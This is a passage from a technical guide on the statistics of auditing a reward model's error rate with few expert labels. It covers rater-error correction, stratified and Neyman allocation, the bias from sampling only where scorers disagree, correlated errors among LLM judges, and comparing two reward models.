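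The correction needs a value for $e$, which the auditor can estimate without knowing any right answers by giving some pairs to a second expert. Two experts disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$, or 18% of the time when $e$ is 10%. If $d$ is the observed rate of disagreement, then

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2d}}{2}$$

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces estimating raters' reliability from their disagreements back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. Later models allow for some items being harder than others.

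Second labels use part of the same labeling budget. If the auditor labels 150 pairs and has another expert repeat 50 of them, the two should disagree on about nine, and the estimate of $e$ will have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. That error adds uncertainty to the corrected error rate.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, suggest another way to save labels: collect two per pair, and a third only if the first two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority of three but uses 2.18 labels per pair on average, so the label budget covers about 92 pairs. The table compares the options at a true rate of 14% and a mistake rate of 10%. The last column gives a typical distance from the truth, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

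| Use of 200 labels | Pairs | Average result | Standard error | Typical distance from 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each, no correction | 200 | 21.2% | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| Majority of three | 67 | 16.0% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Two labels, third if they disagree | 92 | 16.0% | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| One label each, corrected, $e$ already known | 200 | 14.0% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| One label each, 50 pairs repeated to estimate $e$ | 150 | 14.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |

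Single labels are the best option if an earlier project has measured $e$, and the worst if the auditor doesn't correct for it. When the auditor must estimate $e$ from the same 200 labels, the correction has little advantage over voting. With more careful experts, even uncorrected single labels are more accurate than voting. At a mistake rate of 2%, they are typically 2.9 points from the truth, compared with more than 4 for a majority of three.

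The mistake rate may be higher than 10% on difficult material. In *SurveyReview* (2026), a test of systems that review academic survey papers, two annotators independently rated 280 items and disagreed on 25% of them. The formula would give a mistake rate of about 15% if these had been two-way choices, but the comparison is loose because the ratings were on a graded scale and most disagreements were by a single step. When ties are counted, the MultiPref experts disagreed about half the time, a rate that would mean they were guessing if their choices had been two-way.

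### What the correction assumes

Double-labelling can only reveal mistakes that experts don't share. If a whole profession learned the same outdated guideline, two experts will agree on the wrong answer and the estimated mistake rate will be too low. Dorner and Hardt give the extreme case, in which all raters are right on the same items and wrong on the rest, so they never disagree and voting doesn't improve the labels.

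Uneven difficulty causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose experts make no mistakes on half the pairs and make mistakes 20% of the time on the other half, so their average mistake rate is 10%. They will disagree on 16% of pairs, and the formula will give a mistake rate of 8.8% instead of 10%.

The correction also assumes that experts are just as likely to err when the reward model is wrong as when it is right, but difficult pairs may well cause both to err. Suppose experts make 1,000 mistakes across the pool of 10,000 pairs (10%), with 420 on the 1,400 pairs that the reward model gets wrong and 580 on the other 8,600. The audit then measures 980 + 580 = 1,560 errors, or 15.6%, which is close to the true 14%. The correction gives (15.6 − 10) / 0.8 = 7%, half the true rate. An auditor who suspects this pattern should report both the raw and corrected figures. They could also ask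 a senior panel to settle a sample of pairs, including some where the first expert agreed with the reward model, to measure separately how often experts err when the reward model is right and when it is wrong.

### More pairs or more experts per pair

The best number of labels per pair depends on the purpose of the audit. Dorner and Hardt proved that, when the goal is to choose the better of two classifiers and the label budget is fixed and sufficiently large, labeling many items once beats labeling fewer items several times and taking the majority vote. They believe the same holds for small budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exception. A reward model acts as such a classifier when it chooses between two responses.

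This is because random expert mistakes shrink the measured gap between two models but don't, on average, reverse it. With a mistake rate of 10%, the measured gap is 80% of the real one. Taking the majority of three labels per pair raises that to 94%, a factor of 1.18, but the same number of labels then covers a third as many pairs, which raises the noise by a factor of about 1.73. Even with experts barely better than chance, three labels can't increase the measured gap by more than a factor of 1.5. The theorem can fail if experts' mistakes systematically favour the worse model. Dorner and Hardt also exclude estimating one classifier's exact error rate. The example does this, so the bias from expert mistakes doesn't cancel.

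In simulations comparing two models by accuracy against the majority view, one or very few raters per item usually worked best. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a simulator to five datasets on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety, and tested different ways of allocating 100 to 50,000 labels. With 2,500 labels on toxicity, the better of two simulated models scored higher in 86% of runs with one rater per item and 65% with ten. One dataset of job-related tweets with 12 categories was an exception. The simulator has not been tested on newly collected labels.

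*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by part of the same team, recommends more than ten raters per item when the goal is to capture the range of opinion about each item, but finds that adding items helps more when the goal is to match the majority. The error rate in the example is measured against the majority. Repeated labels are also useful when each item needs a dependable score of its own. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests language models on making drawings, plans 12 ratings per drawing because a single human rating of creativity had a reliability of only 0.39 in earlier data.

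One rater per item is not always the best choice. The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treat the ratings of one item as unrelated to the ratings of any other, but in practice the same person rates many items and brings the same leanings to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) took this into account by resampling real raters. On toxic comments that crowdworkers had rated in batches of 20, the smallest budget that could reliably separate two models on accuracy rose from 500 labels to 2,500 when the batches were kept intact. One rater per item was still best there, but on two other datasets the best numbers were 40 and 100. Those datasets concern offensiveness and safety, where people differ in their values, and the budgets were 5,000 labels or more, so the figures don't carry over directly to 200 verdicts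 from specialists.

The warning about shared raters applies here too, and the design effect shows how much information is lost. If four experts label 50 pairs each and the correlation between labels by the same expert is only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The 200 labels then provide about as much evidence of what the profession at large would say as 101 independent labels. If 20 experts label ten pairs each, the equivalent is about 169. An auditor can gain more by spreading the pairs at random among more experts than by paying for a second opinion on each pair, provided the extra experts are equally good.

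## Splitting the pool into groups and sharing out the labels

A random draw of 200 pairs contains 40 on average from group B, the pairs on which the judge and the reward model disagree, but it will often contain 34 or 46. The reward model is wrong on half of group B, so drawing too many of these pairs makes it look worse than it is. With 50 pairs from group B, the estimated error rate would average about 16%, and with 30 it would average about 12%. The auditor can remove this source of error without more expert labels, because the judge's labels already show that group B is exactly 20% of the pool.

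### Stratified sampling step by step

Statisticians call the method stratified sampling and the groups strata. It has four steps:

1. Divide the pool into groups that don't overlap, using only information that exists for every pair before any expert sees it.
2. Decide how many labels each group will get.
3. Draw that many pairs at random within each group and send them to the experts.
4. Compute the error rate in each group, then average the rates, weighting each group by its share of the pool.

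If group $g$ holds a share $W_g$ of the pool and the experts find an error rate of $\hat{p}_g$ in its sample, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_g W_g\,\hat{p}_g$$

Suppose group A holds 80% of the pool and group B holds 20%. The auditor draws 160 random pairs from A and 40 from B, and the experts find 8 errors in A and 20 in B. The estimated error rate for the pool is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. Over repeated audits, these estimates average out to the true rate, because the estimates for each group average out to that group's true rate. This holds however the auditor divides the labels, as long as every group gets some.

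The draws in different groups are independent, so their variances add. Multiplying a rate by $W_g$ multiplies its variance by $W_g^2$, which gives

$$\text{variance} = \sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of labels in the group. In a real audit, the auditor replaces $p_g$ with the observed rate and divides by $n_g - 1$ instead of $n_g$.

### Proportional allocation

The split of 160 and 40 is proportional allocation, in which each group's share of the labels equals its share of the pool. The variance is 0.64 × 0.0475 / 160 + 0.04 × 0.25 / 40 = 0.00044, so the standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample.

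Proportional allocation improves the estimate because the groups have different error rates. A single randomly drawn label has a variance of 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120. Of this, 0.088 is variation within the groups, and the remaining 0.032 comes from the difference in error rate between groups A and B. Proportional allocation removes this second part, which is 27% of the total. If both groups had an error rate of 14%, grouping would make no difference.

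An auditor who already has labels for a simple random sample can get nearly the same benefit by sorting the 200 labels into groups A and B and applying the same weights. This is called post-stratification, and its standard error in the example is also 2.1 points. The auditor has to choose the groups without looking at the experts' verdicts, because trying several groupings and keeping the one with the result they like best would bias the estimate.

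### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation does not take into account how much a label in each group lowers the variance. Adding one label to group $g$ lowers it by about $W_g^2\,p_g(1-p_g)/n_g^2$. The reward model is nearly always right in group A, so another label there usually confirms what the auditor expected. Under the split of 160 and 40, an extra label in group B lowers the variance about five times as much as one in group A.

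Moving labels from group A to group B therefore helps until an extra label is worth the same in both. That happens when each group's number of labels is proportional to its share of the pool times its standard deviation:

$$n_g \propto W_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$$

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. In the example, group A has a weight of 0.8 × 0.218 = 0.174 and group B has a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing 200 labels in that ratio gives 127 to group A and 73 to group B. The standard error falls to 1.9 points, the same as with 320 randomly drawn labels.

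| Split of 200 labels | Group A | Group B | Standard error | 95% margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 160 | about 40 | 2.5 | ±4.8 | 200 |
| Proportional | 160 | 40 | 2.1 | ±4.1 | 274 |
| Neyman | 127 | 73 | 1.9 | ±3.8 | 320 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | ±3.9 | 298 |
| Mostly group B | 40 | 160 | 2.9 | ±5.6 | 146 |

The last row shows that an auditor can give group A too few labels. Group A still holds 400 of the pool's 1,400 errors, and 40 labels are too few to estimate its error rate well. Any split that gives group A between 58 and 176 labels is better than a random sample.

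When the groups' shares of the labels differ from their shares of the pairs, weighting can change the estimated error rate substantially. Neyman allocation samples nearly twice as many pairs from group B as random sampling would, so the experts would find errors in about 21% of the 200 labelled pairs. Suppose they find 6 errors in group A's 127 pairs and 37 in group B's 73. The raw error rate is 43 / 200 = 21.5%, but the weighted rate is 0.8 × 4.7% + 0.2 × 50.7% = 13.9%, with a 95% interval of 10.2% to 17.7%. Publishing the raw rate would therefore overstate the reward model's estimated error rate by about half.

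If the pairs in group B also take experts longer to judge, the auditor should divide each group's figure by the square root of the time per label. When a pair takes three minutes in group A and six in group B, this splits ten hours of expert time into about 110 labels for group A and 45 for group B.

### Allocating labels when the error rates are unknown

Neyman's formula needs the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so the auditor has to guess them. A bad guess makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the result, because the guessed rates only decide how many labels each group gets. The estimate itself uses the known group sizes and the new labels. The square root in the formula also reduces the effect of a bad guess. A group with a 50% error rate should get only 2.3 times as many labels per pair as a group with a 5% rate. An auditor who guessed 10% instead of 5% and 40%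 instead of 50% would choose 142 and 58 labels, and the standard error would be 2.0 points instead of 1.9.

The easiest way to guess each group's rate is to use past audits. If the rate in group A has risen from 5% to 15% since the last audit, splitting the labels according to the old rates gives a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.7 for the best possible split.

Without a past audit, the auditor can run a pilot, labelling perhaps 30 pairs from each group before dividing up the other 140. A pilot this small may find no errors in a good group, which happens 21% of the time if the group's error rate is 5%. The estimated standard deviation for group A is then zero, and the formula assigns all 140 remaining labels to group B. The audit's estimated error rate will be about 10% with a margin of ±1.5 points, which excludes the true rate of 14%.

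A simple protection is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct pick to each group's pilot. Zero errors in 30 then counts as 1 in 32, or 3.1%, and the formula gives group A 116 labels in total. The standard error is 1.95 points, almost the best possible. The auditor can also guarantee each group a minimum, such as half its proportional share. In the example, group A would then get at least 80 labels, and the standard error would be 2.2 points in the worst case.

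Some methods update the allocation after every label instead of once. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* does this for repeated queries to a language-model judge, sending more queries to the items whose scores vary most. On the public HelpSteer2 dataset, this method had a smaller worst-case error than equal shares. Machine labels cost little, so an early mistake is easy to correct. With 200 expert labels, a single pilot and a minimum number of labels per group are easier to run and explain.

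### How many groups 200 labels can support

Every group needs at least two labels, because the variation within a group can't be estimated from one. An audit with 200 labels could therefore have up to 100 groups, but the practical limit is much lower because the interval depends on the error rate observed in each group. With ten groups of 20 labels, a group with a true error rate of 5% has a 36% chance of showing no errors, in which case it adds nothing to the estimated standard error. If this happens in several groups, the interval will be too narrow.

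Each further split brings a smaller gain. Suppose the reward margin, the gap between the two scores, divides group A into 4,000 pairs with an error rate of 8% and 4,000 with a rate of 2%. With the best allocation, going from two groups to three lowers the standard error from 1.94 points to 1.87. But the group with the 2% error rate gets only 42 labels, and the auditor has a 43% chance of finding no errors in it.

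Splitting group B would help more. If the margin divided it into 1,000 pairs with an 80% error rate and 1,000 with a 20% rate, the standard error would fall to 1.80 points. Each half would get about 31 labels, enough to find several errors. A new split is worth making when a group's error rate is still near 50% and the auditor has some reason to think the two halves differ.

For a budget of 200, two to four groups is sensible. Larger studies have also found that adding groups soon stops helping. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) checked the grades that language models gave to documents for their relevance to a search query. The study drew human grades one at a time, in proportion to group size, until the margin of error was small enough. For one model, Qwen3 30B, a simple random sample needed 1,152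 human grades on average, while two groups needed 915, five needed 818 and seven needed 879. On another test collection, the same model needed 302 grades with two groups, 115 with six and 147 with seven. Each average covers only ten runs, so small differences may be chance.

### What to group by

A good grouping variable separates pairs that the reward model gets wrong from pairs that it gets right. Grouping removes more variance when the groups' error rates are further apart, but modest differences remove very little. Two equal groups with error rates of 10% and 18% would remove about 1% of the variance, while rates of 4% and 24% would remove 8%. Grouping by the judge's agreement in the example removes 27%.

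Merlo and colleagues tested five variables that are available without human labels: the model's grade, the probability it assigned to that grade, two measures of how far this probability exceeded those of the alternatives, and perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own output. The grade was the best single predictor of whether the model was wrong in all nine combinations of three models and three test collections. Its pseudo-R² (a measure of fit between 0 and 1) was 0.21 to 0.62, compared with 0.03 to 0.26 for the probability. The models made most of their mistakes on particular grades.

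Simple random sampling needed 451 to 1,534 human grades, and grouping by grade cut that number by 12% to 76%. These reductions are for estimating the average distance between the model's grade and the human's on scales of three or four grades, so they won't carry over directly to an error rate.

A reward model has no equivalent of the grade, because we learn nothing about the responses from whether it picked the first or the second. The closest substitute is whether it agrees with a judge. This is more useful when the judge's mistakes are more independent of the reward model's. If the judge shares most of the reward model's biases, their shared errors will fall in group A, where the two agree. The groups' error rates will then be closer together, and grouping will improve precision less, though the estimate will still be unbiased.

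Grouping by reward margin requires no new scoring, since the scores already exist. According to the Bradley-Terry equation, a half-point lead means a 38% chance that raters preferred the other response, and a three-point lead means a 5% chance. The margin would be an excellent grouping variable if experts' verdicts followed the same pattern, but the reward model was trained on lay raters' preferences and may give the wrong response a large lead where those raters were fooled. The weak results for probability in the study by Merlo and colleagues are another reason for caution. An auditor can check by sorting the labels from an old audit by margin and seeing whether the error rate changes.

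Grouping by response length is useful if the reward model overrates long answers. The auditor should then group by whether the response the model preferred was much longer than the other, since the combined length of the two wouldn't reveal the bias. Grouping by domain usually does a poor job of separating the model's errors from its correct choices, unless the model fails badly in one subject. It is mainly useful for guaranteeing labels in a domain that somebody needs to know about.

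### One rate for the pool or one for each domain

Suppose the pool covers three medical specialties, with 7,000, 2,500 and 500 pairs, and the error rate is 14% in each. An auditor who cares only about the overall rate would use proportional allocation, which gives the smallest specialty 10 labels. The estimated error rate for that specialty would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the audit would provide almost no information about it. Equal allocation measures all three specialties about equally well but makes the overall estimate less precise. A common compromise is to allocate labels in proportion to the square root of each group's size.

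| Standard error, in points | Proportional (140, 50, 10) | Square root (107, 64, 29) | Equal (67, 67, 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest specialty | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Middle specialty | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Smallest specialty | 11.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Whole pool | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The square-root rule is a good compromise here because it nearly halves the standard error for the smallest specialty and adds only about 0.2 points to the standard error for the whole pool. Equal allocation gives the overall estimate the same precision as only 120 random labels, and the margin for each specialty is still about ±8 points, too wide to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 17%.

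Grouping by specialty and judge agreement together would make six groups, and proportional allocation would give the smallest of them only two labels.

### How much a better allocation saves

Grouping the pool often improves precision more than the further step of allocating labels unequally across the groups. In the example, matching the precision of 200 randomly sampled labels takes 146 labels with proportional allocation and 125 with Neyman allocation.

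Kim works out the same trade-off when the expert labels also correct a judge's ratings of every item, a technique explained in the section on correcting cheap labels. Allocation then depends on the variation that the judge fails to predict. Kim's main example has two groups of 500 items. The judge accounts for 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 30% in the other, and the goal is the precision of 200 human ratings. The smallest design that reaches this goal uses 33 ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. A design with 150 and 45 also reaches it but uses 195.

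That comparison overstates the benefit of the best split, since few auditors would send most of their experts to the group where the judge is already reliable. By Kim's formula, reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings, so the best split needs about seven fewer. Across a range of settings, Kim finds savings over a single rate of up to 12.9% when the judge accounts for 80% of the variation in one group and 10% in the other. With 60% and 30%, the savings barely exceed 2%. They are larger when the group that the judge predicts well makes up most of the pool. All of these figures come from formulas, and Kim ran no experiment to check them.

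Kim's design also depends on a pilot to measure how well the judge predicts human ratings. If a small pilot overestimates this, the auditor will collect too few human ratings and miss the target precision. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate or trying several plausible ones.

### Picking a representative sample for a very small budget

With 20 labels instead of 200, even a split into two groups leaves a lot to chance. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues compared seven ways to choose items for measuring how well a language-model judge agrees with humans, including random sampling, stratified sampling and selection by disagreement among models. They used four datasets of rated text and measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is high when two raters' scores rise and fall together. A cluster-based method did best. Their abstract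 reports improvements in precision over random sampling of up to 41%, and their poster reports up to 31% at low budgets. Both figures are best cases, so the gain in a typical audit is likely to be smaller.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, picks the most typical of 20 random subsets of the required size. Other language models had already scored every item, so the team computed how well the judge agreed with those models on each subset and on the full set. Humans then labelled only the subset whose agreement was closest to that of the full set. The experiment covered 75 combinations of five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels. Across four correlation measures, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

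For the audit in the example, the method is less useful than those figures suggest. Its advantage over random selection shrank as the number of labels grew. In single trials, it beat random selection 57% to 64% of the time with five labels, depending on the measure, but only 47% to 53% of the time with 50. The team also tested it on the judge's mean squared error, which is the closest of their measures to an error rate because the square of a 0-or-1 mistake is still 0 or 1. On that measure, it beat random selection in only 46% of single trials, although its average error was lower in 63% of the comparisons. The method is also designed to give a good single estimate, not the confidence interval an audit needs.

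Metric Match relies on the other models agreeing with the judge in roughly the way humans do. On one set of ratings, about the outcomes reported in medical summaries, the judges' scores were essentially unrelated to the human scores, and Metric Match had a larger average error than random selection in 70% to 90% of the comparisons. An auditor can't rule this out beforehand, because auditors buy labels partly to find out whether judges resemble experts.

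### Where grouping did not help

Unell, Boneh and colleagues also tried a form of stratified sampling that took equal numbers of items at each judge score and computed the result without weights. Metric Match beat it on average error in 79% of comparisons, nearly as often as it beat random selection (84%). In the example, this form of sampling would mean 100 labels from each group and an estimate of (5% + 50%) / 2 = 27.5%, almost twice the true rate. The test shows that leaving out the weights hurts accuracy, but it isn't evidence against stratified sampling done properly.

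Merlo and colleagues found a more serious failure that occurred even with correct weights. They repeated their experiment with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Grouping by grade saved up to 20% of the human grades on two collections, but on the third it needed 1.3 to 2.3 times as many grades as simple random sampling, for all three models. The models had marked over 85% of the documents in that collection as irrelevant, so proportional sampling took most of the human grades from one large group, but the formula for kappa requires a reasonable number from every group.

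An error rate doesn't have this problem because it is a plain average. An auditor who wants to report kappa as well should set a larger minimum for the small groups before drawing the sample, or take a simple random sample and accept a wider interval on the error rate.

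## Labelling where models disagree, and the bias this causes

In group A, the 8,000 pairs on which the judge and the reward model make the same pick, the expert will confirm the reward model's pick 19 times out of 20, so labelling these pairs seems largely a waste of expert time. On each pair in group B, the two systems made opposite picks, so one of them must be wrong, and the expert's label shows which. Experts would find about 100 of the reward model's errors by labelling 200 pairs from group B, compared with about 28 by labelling 200 random pairs from the whole pool.

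Disagreement sampling means sending experts the pairs on which automatic scorers disagree. It grew out of query by committee, a 1992 method for choosing training data in which several models vote and a person labels the examples that split the vote. It is a good way to collect errors to study, but its record as a source of training data is mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement sampling did no better than random selection for training language reward models. An error rate measured this way is biased unless the auditor corrects for the selection, which is sometimes impossible.

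### The bias from unweighted samples

The table compares four ways to use the 200 labels, assuming that the experts find errors at exactly the true rates.

| Where the 200 labels go | Errors found | Unweighted error rate | Bias, in points | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the pool | 28 | 14% | 0 | 14% |
| 127 from A, 73 from B | 43 | 21% | +7 | 14% |
| 100 from A, 100 from B | 55 | 27.5% | +13.5 | 14% |
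| 200 from B | 100 | 50% | +36 | impossible |

An unweighted rate describes a pool with the same mix of pairs as the sample. The 27.5% in the third row is wrong for this pool because group B makes up half of the sample but only a fifth of the pool. It would be correct for a pool split evenly between groups A and B, like the new policy's pool in the section on choosing outputs. A larger sample with the same mix would narrow the interval but leave the bias unchanged.

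Group weights remove the bias in the second and third rows, so an auditor can oversample disagreements as heavily as they like, provided every pair has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### Pairs that can never be drawn

In the last row, pairs in group A have no chance of selection, so their weights, which are the inverse of that chance, are undefined. The labels contain no information about the 8,000 pairs on which the two systems agree, and these pairs include 400 of the reward model's 1,400 errors.

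Labelling only disagreements gives a minimum for the error rate. Here the minimum is 20% × 50% = 10%, which assumes that the reward model's pick is right on every pair in group A, where the models agree. If it were wrong on all of those pairs, the error rate would be 90%, and the 200 labels would be exactly the same. Treating the 10% as an estimate of the overall error rate gives an interval from 8.6% to 11.4%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate. Allowing for sampling error, an auditor who labels only disagreements can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at least 8.8%, but has no basis for any upper limit below about 90%.

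The minimum is even weaker if the auditor picks the 200 pairs with the largest disagreements instead of drawing 200 at random from group B. The other 1,800 pairs in group B then have no chance of selection either, and they may not resemble the 200 that were picked. If the experts find 100 errors in the 200 pairs, the auditor can be certain only that the pool contains at least 100 errors, an error rate of at least 1%.

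With 40 labels in group A and 160 in group B, the weighted estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of 2.9 points. But 40 labels are too few to show that group A has almost no errors. If the true error rate there were 5%, the experts would still find no errors in those labels 13% of the time. Even if they found none, the rate in group A could be as high as 7%, which would add almost six points to the error rate for the pool.

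### Why models make the same mistakes

How much disagreement sampling misses depends on how often the scorers are wrong together. On comparison pairs, two wrong scorers always agree, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. Suppose the reward model and the judge have the same error rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The share of the pool that both get wrong is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

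The correlation in the example is 0.17. The table shows what happens at other correlations when both systems still have error rates of 14%.

| Correlation between errors | Pairs both get wrong | Reward model's errors among the disagreements | Minimum error rate from disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | 1,204 | 12.0% |
| 0.17 (the example) | 400 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 0.42 | 702 | 698 | 7.0% |
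| 0.56 | 870 | 530 | 5.3% |

The last two correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured shared errors among language-model judges on comparison pairs from RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models. Leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, even though each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs. These three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21, but they were much less accurate. An auditor needs the error correlation between a reward model and a judge. None of these figures measures that, so they give only a rough idea of how bad the problem could be.

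Errors would coincide simply because some pairs are harder than others, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models found each pair, the correlation between leading judges stayed at 0.47 on RewardBench 2 and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on a set of safety questions.

Shared training material is a more likely cause. If lay raters reward confident answers that contain a subtle mistake, a reward model and a judge trained on such ratings may both learn to prefer those answers, even if they share no code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, suggests that shared errors come from overlapping internet training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architecture. It reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google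 on 568 questions about future events. Those correlations overstate the models' similarity, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The evidence on individual causes of shared errors is less clear. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, sharing a developer raised this overlap by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models overlapped more, even after the analysis accounted for developer.

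Hossain and colleagues tested the fine-tuning explanation by training three small judges with reinforcement learning. The correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was brief and used about 200 pairs, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from the far longer training that commercial models receive.

Choosing a judge from another company only partly reduces shared errors, which suggests that shared origins are not their main cause. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in error correlation between leading judges from the same company and those from different companies. Pairing a leading judge with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

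That doesn't make a weak judge a good choice for finding errors. The small judges were wrong on about a third of pairs. A judge that was wrong on 34% of the example pool, and whose errors had a correlation of 0.07 with the reward model's, would still share about 590 of the reward model's 1,400 errors, more than the example's judge does. It would also disagree with the reward model on over 3,600 pairs, most of which the reward model would have right. The best judge is usually right on the pairs the reward model gets wrong, but the auditor can't identify that judge without expert labels.

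### Agreement among several scorers

An auditor could add more scorers and treat only unanimous pairs as safe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this idea with nine judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

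On the other 681 items, where the panel split, its majority was right 63.1% of the time. The panel therefore gave about 280 wrong verdicts in all, 29 of them unanimous. Sending experts only the split decisions would miss about a tenth of the panel's errors, compared with the 29% that disagreement sampling misses in the example. But the split decisions make up 68% of the items, so the auditor could skip only 32%. Adding scorers reduces the share of errors missed, but also the share of items the auditor can skip.

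The judges in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and the task has no domain experts. Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 pairs from the original RewardBench and got a similar correlation of 0.44. The panel was right on 92.7% of pairs, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.5%.

Shared errors also occur in specialist subjects. On the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

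Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that every scorer shares. Write each scorer's score as the response's true quality plus that scorer's error:

$$s_j = q + e_j$$

Suppose every scorer rates long answers one point too high. The scores, and the differences between scorers, would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the scorers made no such mistake. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an expert's verdict on pairs where the scorers agree.

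Averaging scores has the same limit. If $c$ is the part of the error that all scorers share and $u_j$ is the part specific to scorer $j$, and the parts are independent, then for $J$ scorers

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u_j)$$

The shared part appears only in the first expression, so a panel can have almost no disagreement and still be badly wrong. The average of a panel with a lot of disagreement can also be fairly accurate.

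### Comparing two reward models

Disagreement sampling is the right method for finding which of two reward models is more accurate, because pairs on which the models agree cancel out of the difference. If there are no ties, exactly one model is right on every other pair. Let $d$ be the share of the pool on which the two models disagree and $q$ the share of those disagreements that the first model gets right. The first model gains $dq$ from these pairs and the second gains $d(1-q)$, so

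$$\text{difference in accuracy} = dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1)$$

The auditor knows $d$ exactly, because both models can score the whole pool at almost no cost. Only $q$ needs experts.

Suppose the company is considering a second reward model that disagrees with the first on 1,500 pairs, so $d$ is 15%. An expert labels 100 of them, drawn at random, and the first model is right on 60. The estimated difference is 0.15 × 0.2 = 3 points in favour of the first model, with a standard error of

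$$2d\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} = 0.30 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

A random draw of 100 pairs from the whole pool would contain only about 15 disagreements and give a standard error of 3.9 points. Matching the targeted sample would take about 690 random labels. Targeting reduces the number of labels needed by roughly a factor of $1/d$, so it helps most when the two models are nearly identical, as two versions of a company's own model often are.

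The 3-point difference would be the same whether the models were 97% and 94% accurate or 63% and 60%. The company can estimate both the difference and the error rates from one set of 200 labels by drawing 100 disagreements and 100 agreements at random. If the first model's error rate is 14%, it is wrong on 600 of the disagreements and 800 of the 8,500 agreements. The weighted estimate of its error rate then has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 2.5 from a simple random sample of 200. The standard error of the difference between the models is 1.5 points, compared with 2.7 from the simple random sample. This design is clearly better than a simple random sample for a company that wants to compare two models and also report an error rate.

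### Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition

Using the identity $d(2q-1)$ requires a random sample of the disagreements. A popular variation is to label the largest disagreements instead. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ranks ten public reward models this way, with a method called PMDC.

They began with 1,000 prompts from six public tests of language models, covering subjects such as school maths, coding and general knowledge. They had the prompts rewritten to be harder, in case the reward models had seen the originals in training. Five models, drawn at random from a set of 20, answered each prompt. That gave 5,000 answers and 10,000 possible pairs of answers to the same prompt.

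The reward models use different scales, so the team rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models, $A$ and $B$, the discrepancy on a pair of responses is the difference between their score gaps:

$$D = \left|\,[s_A(1) - s_A(2)] - [s_B(1) - s_B(2)]\,\right|$$

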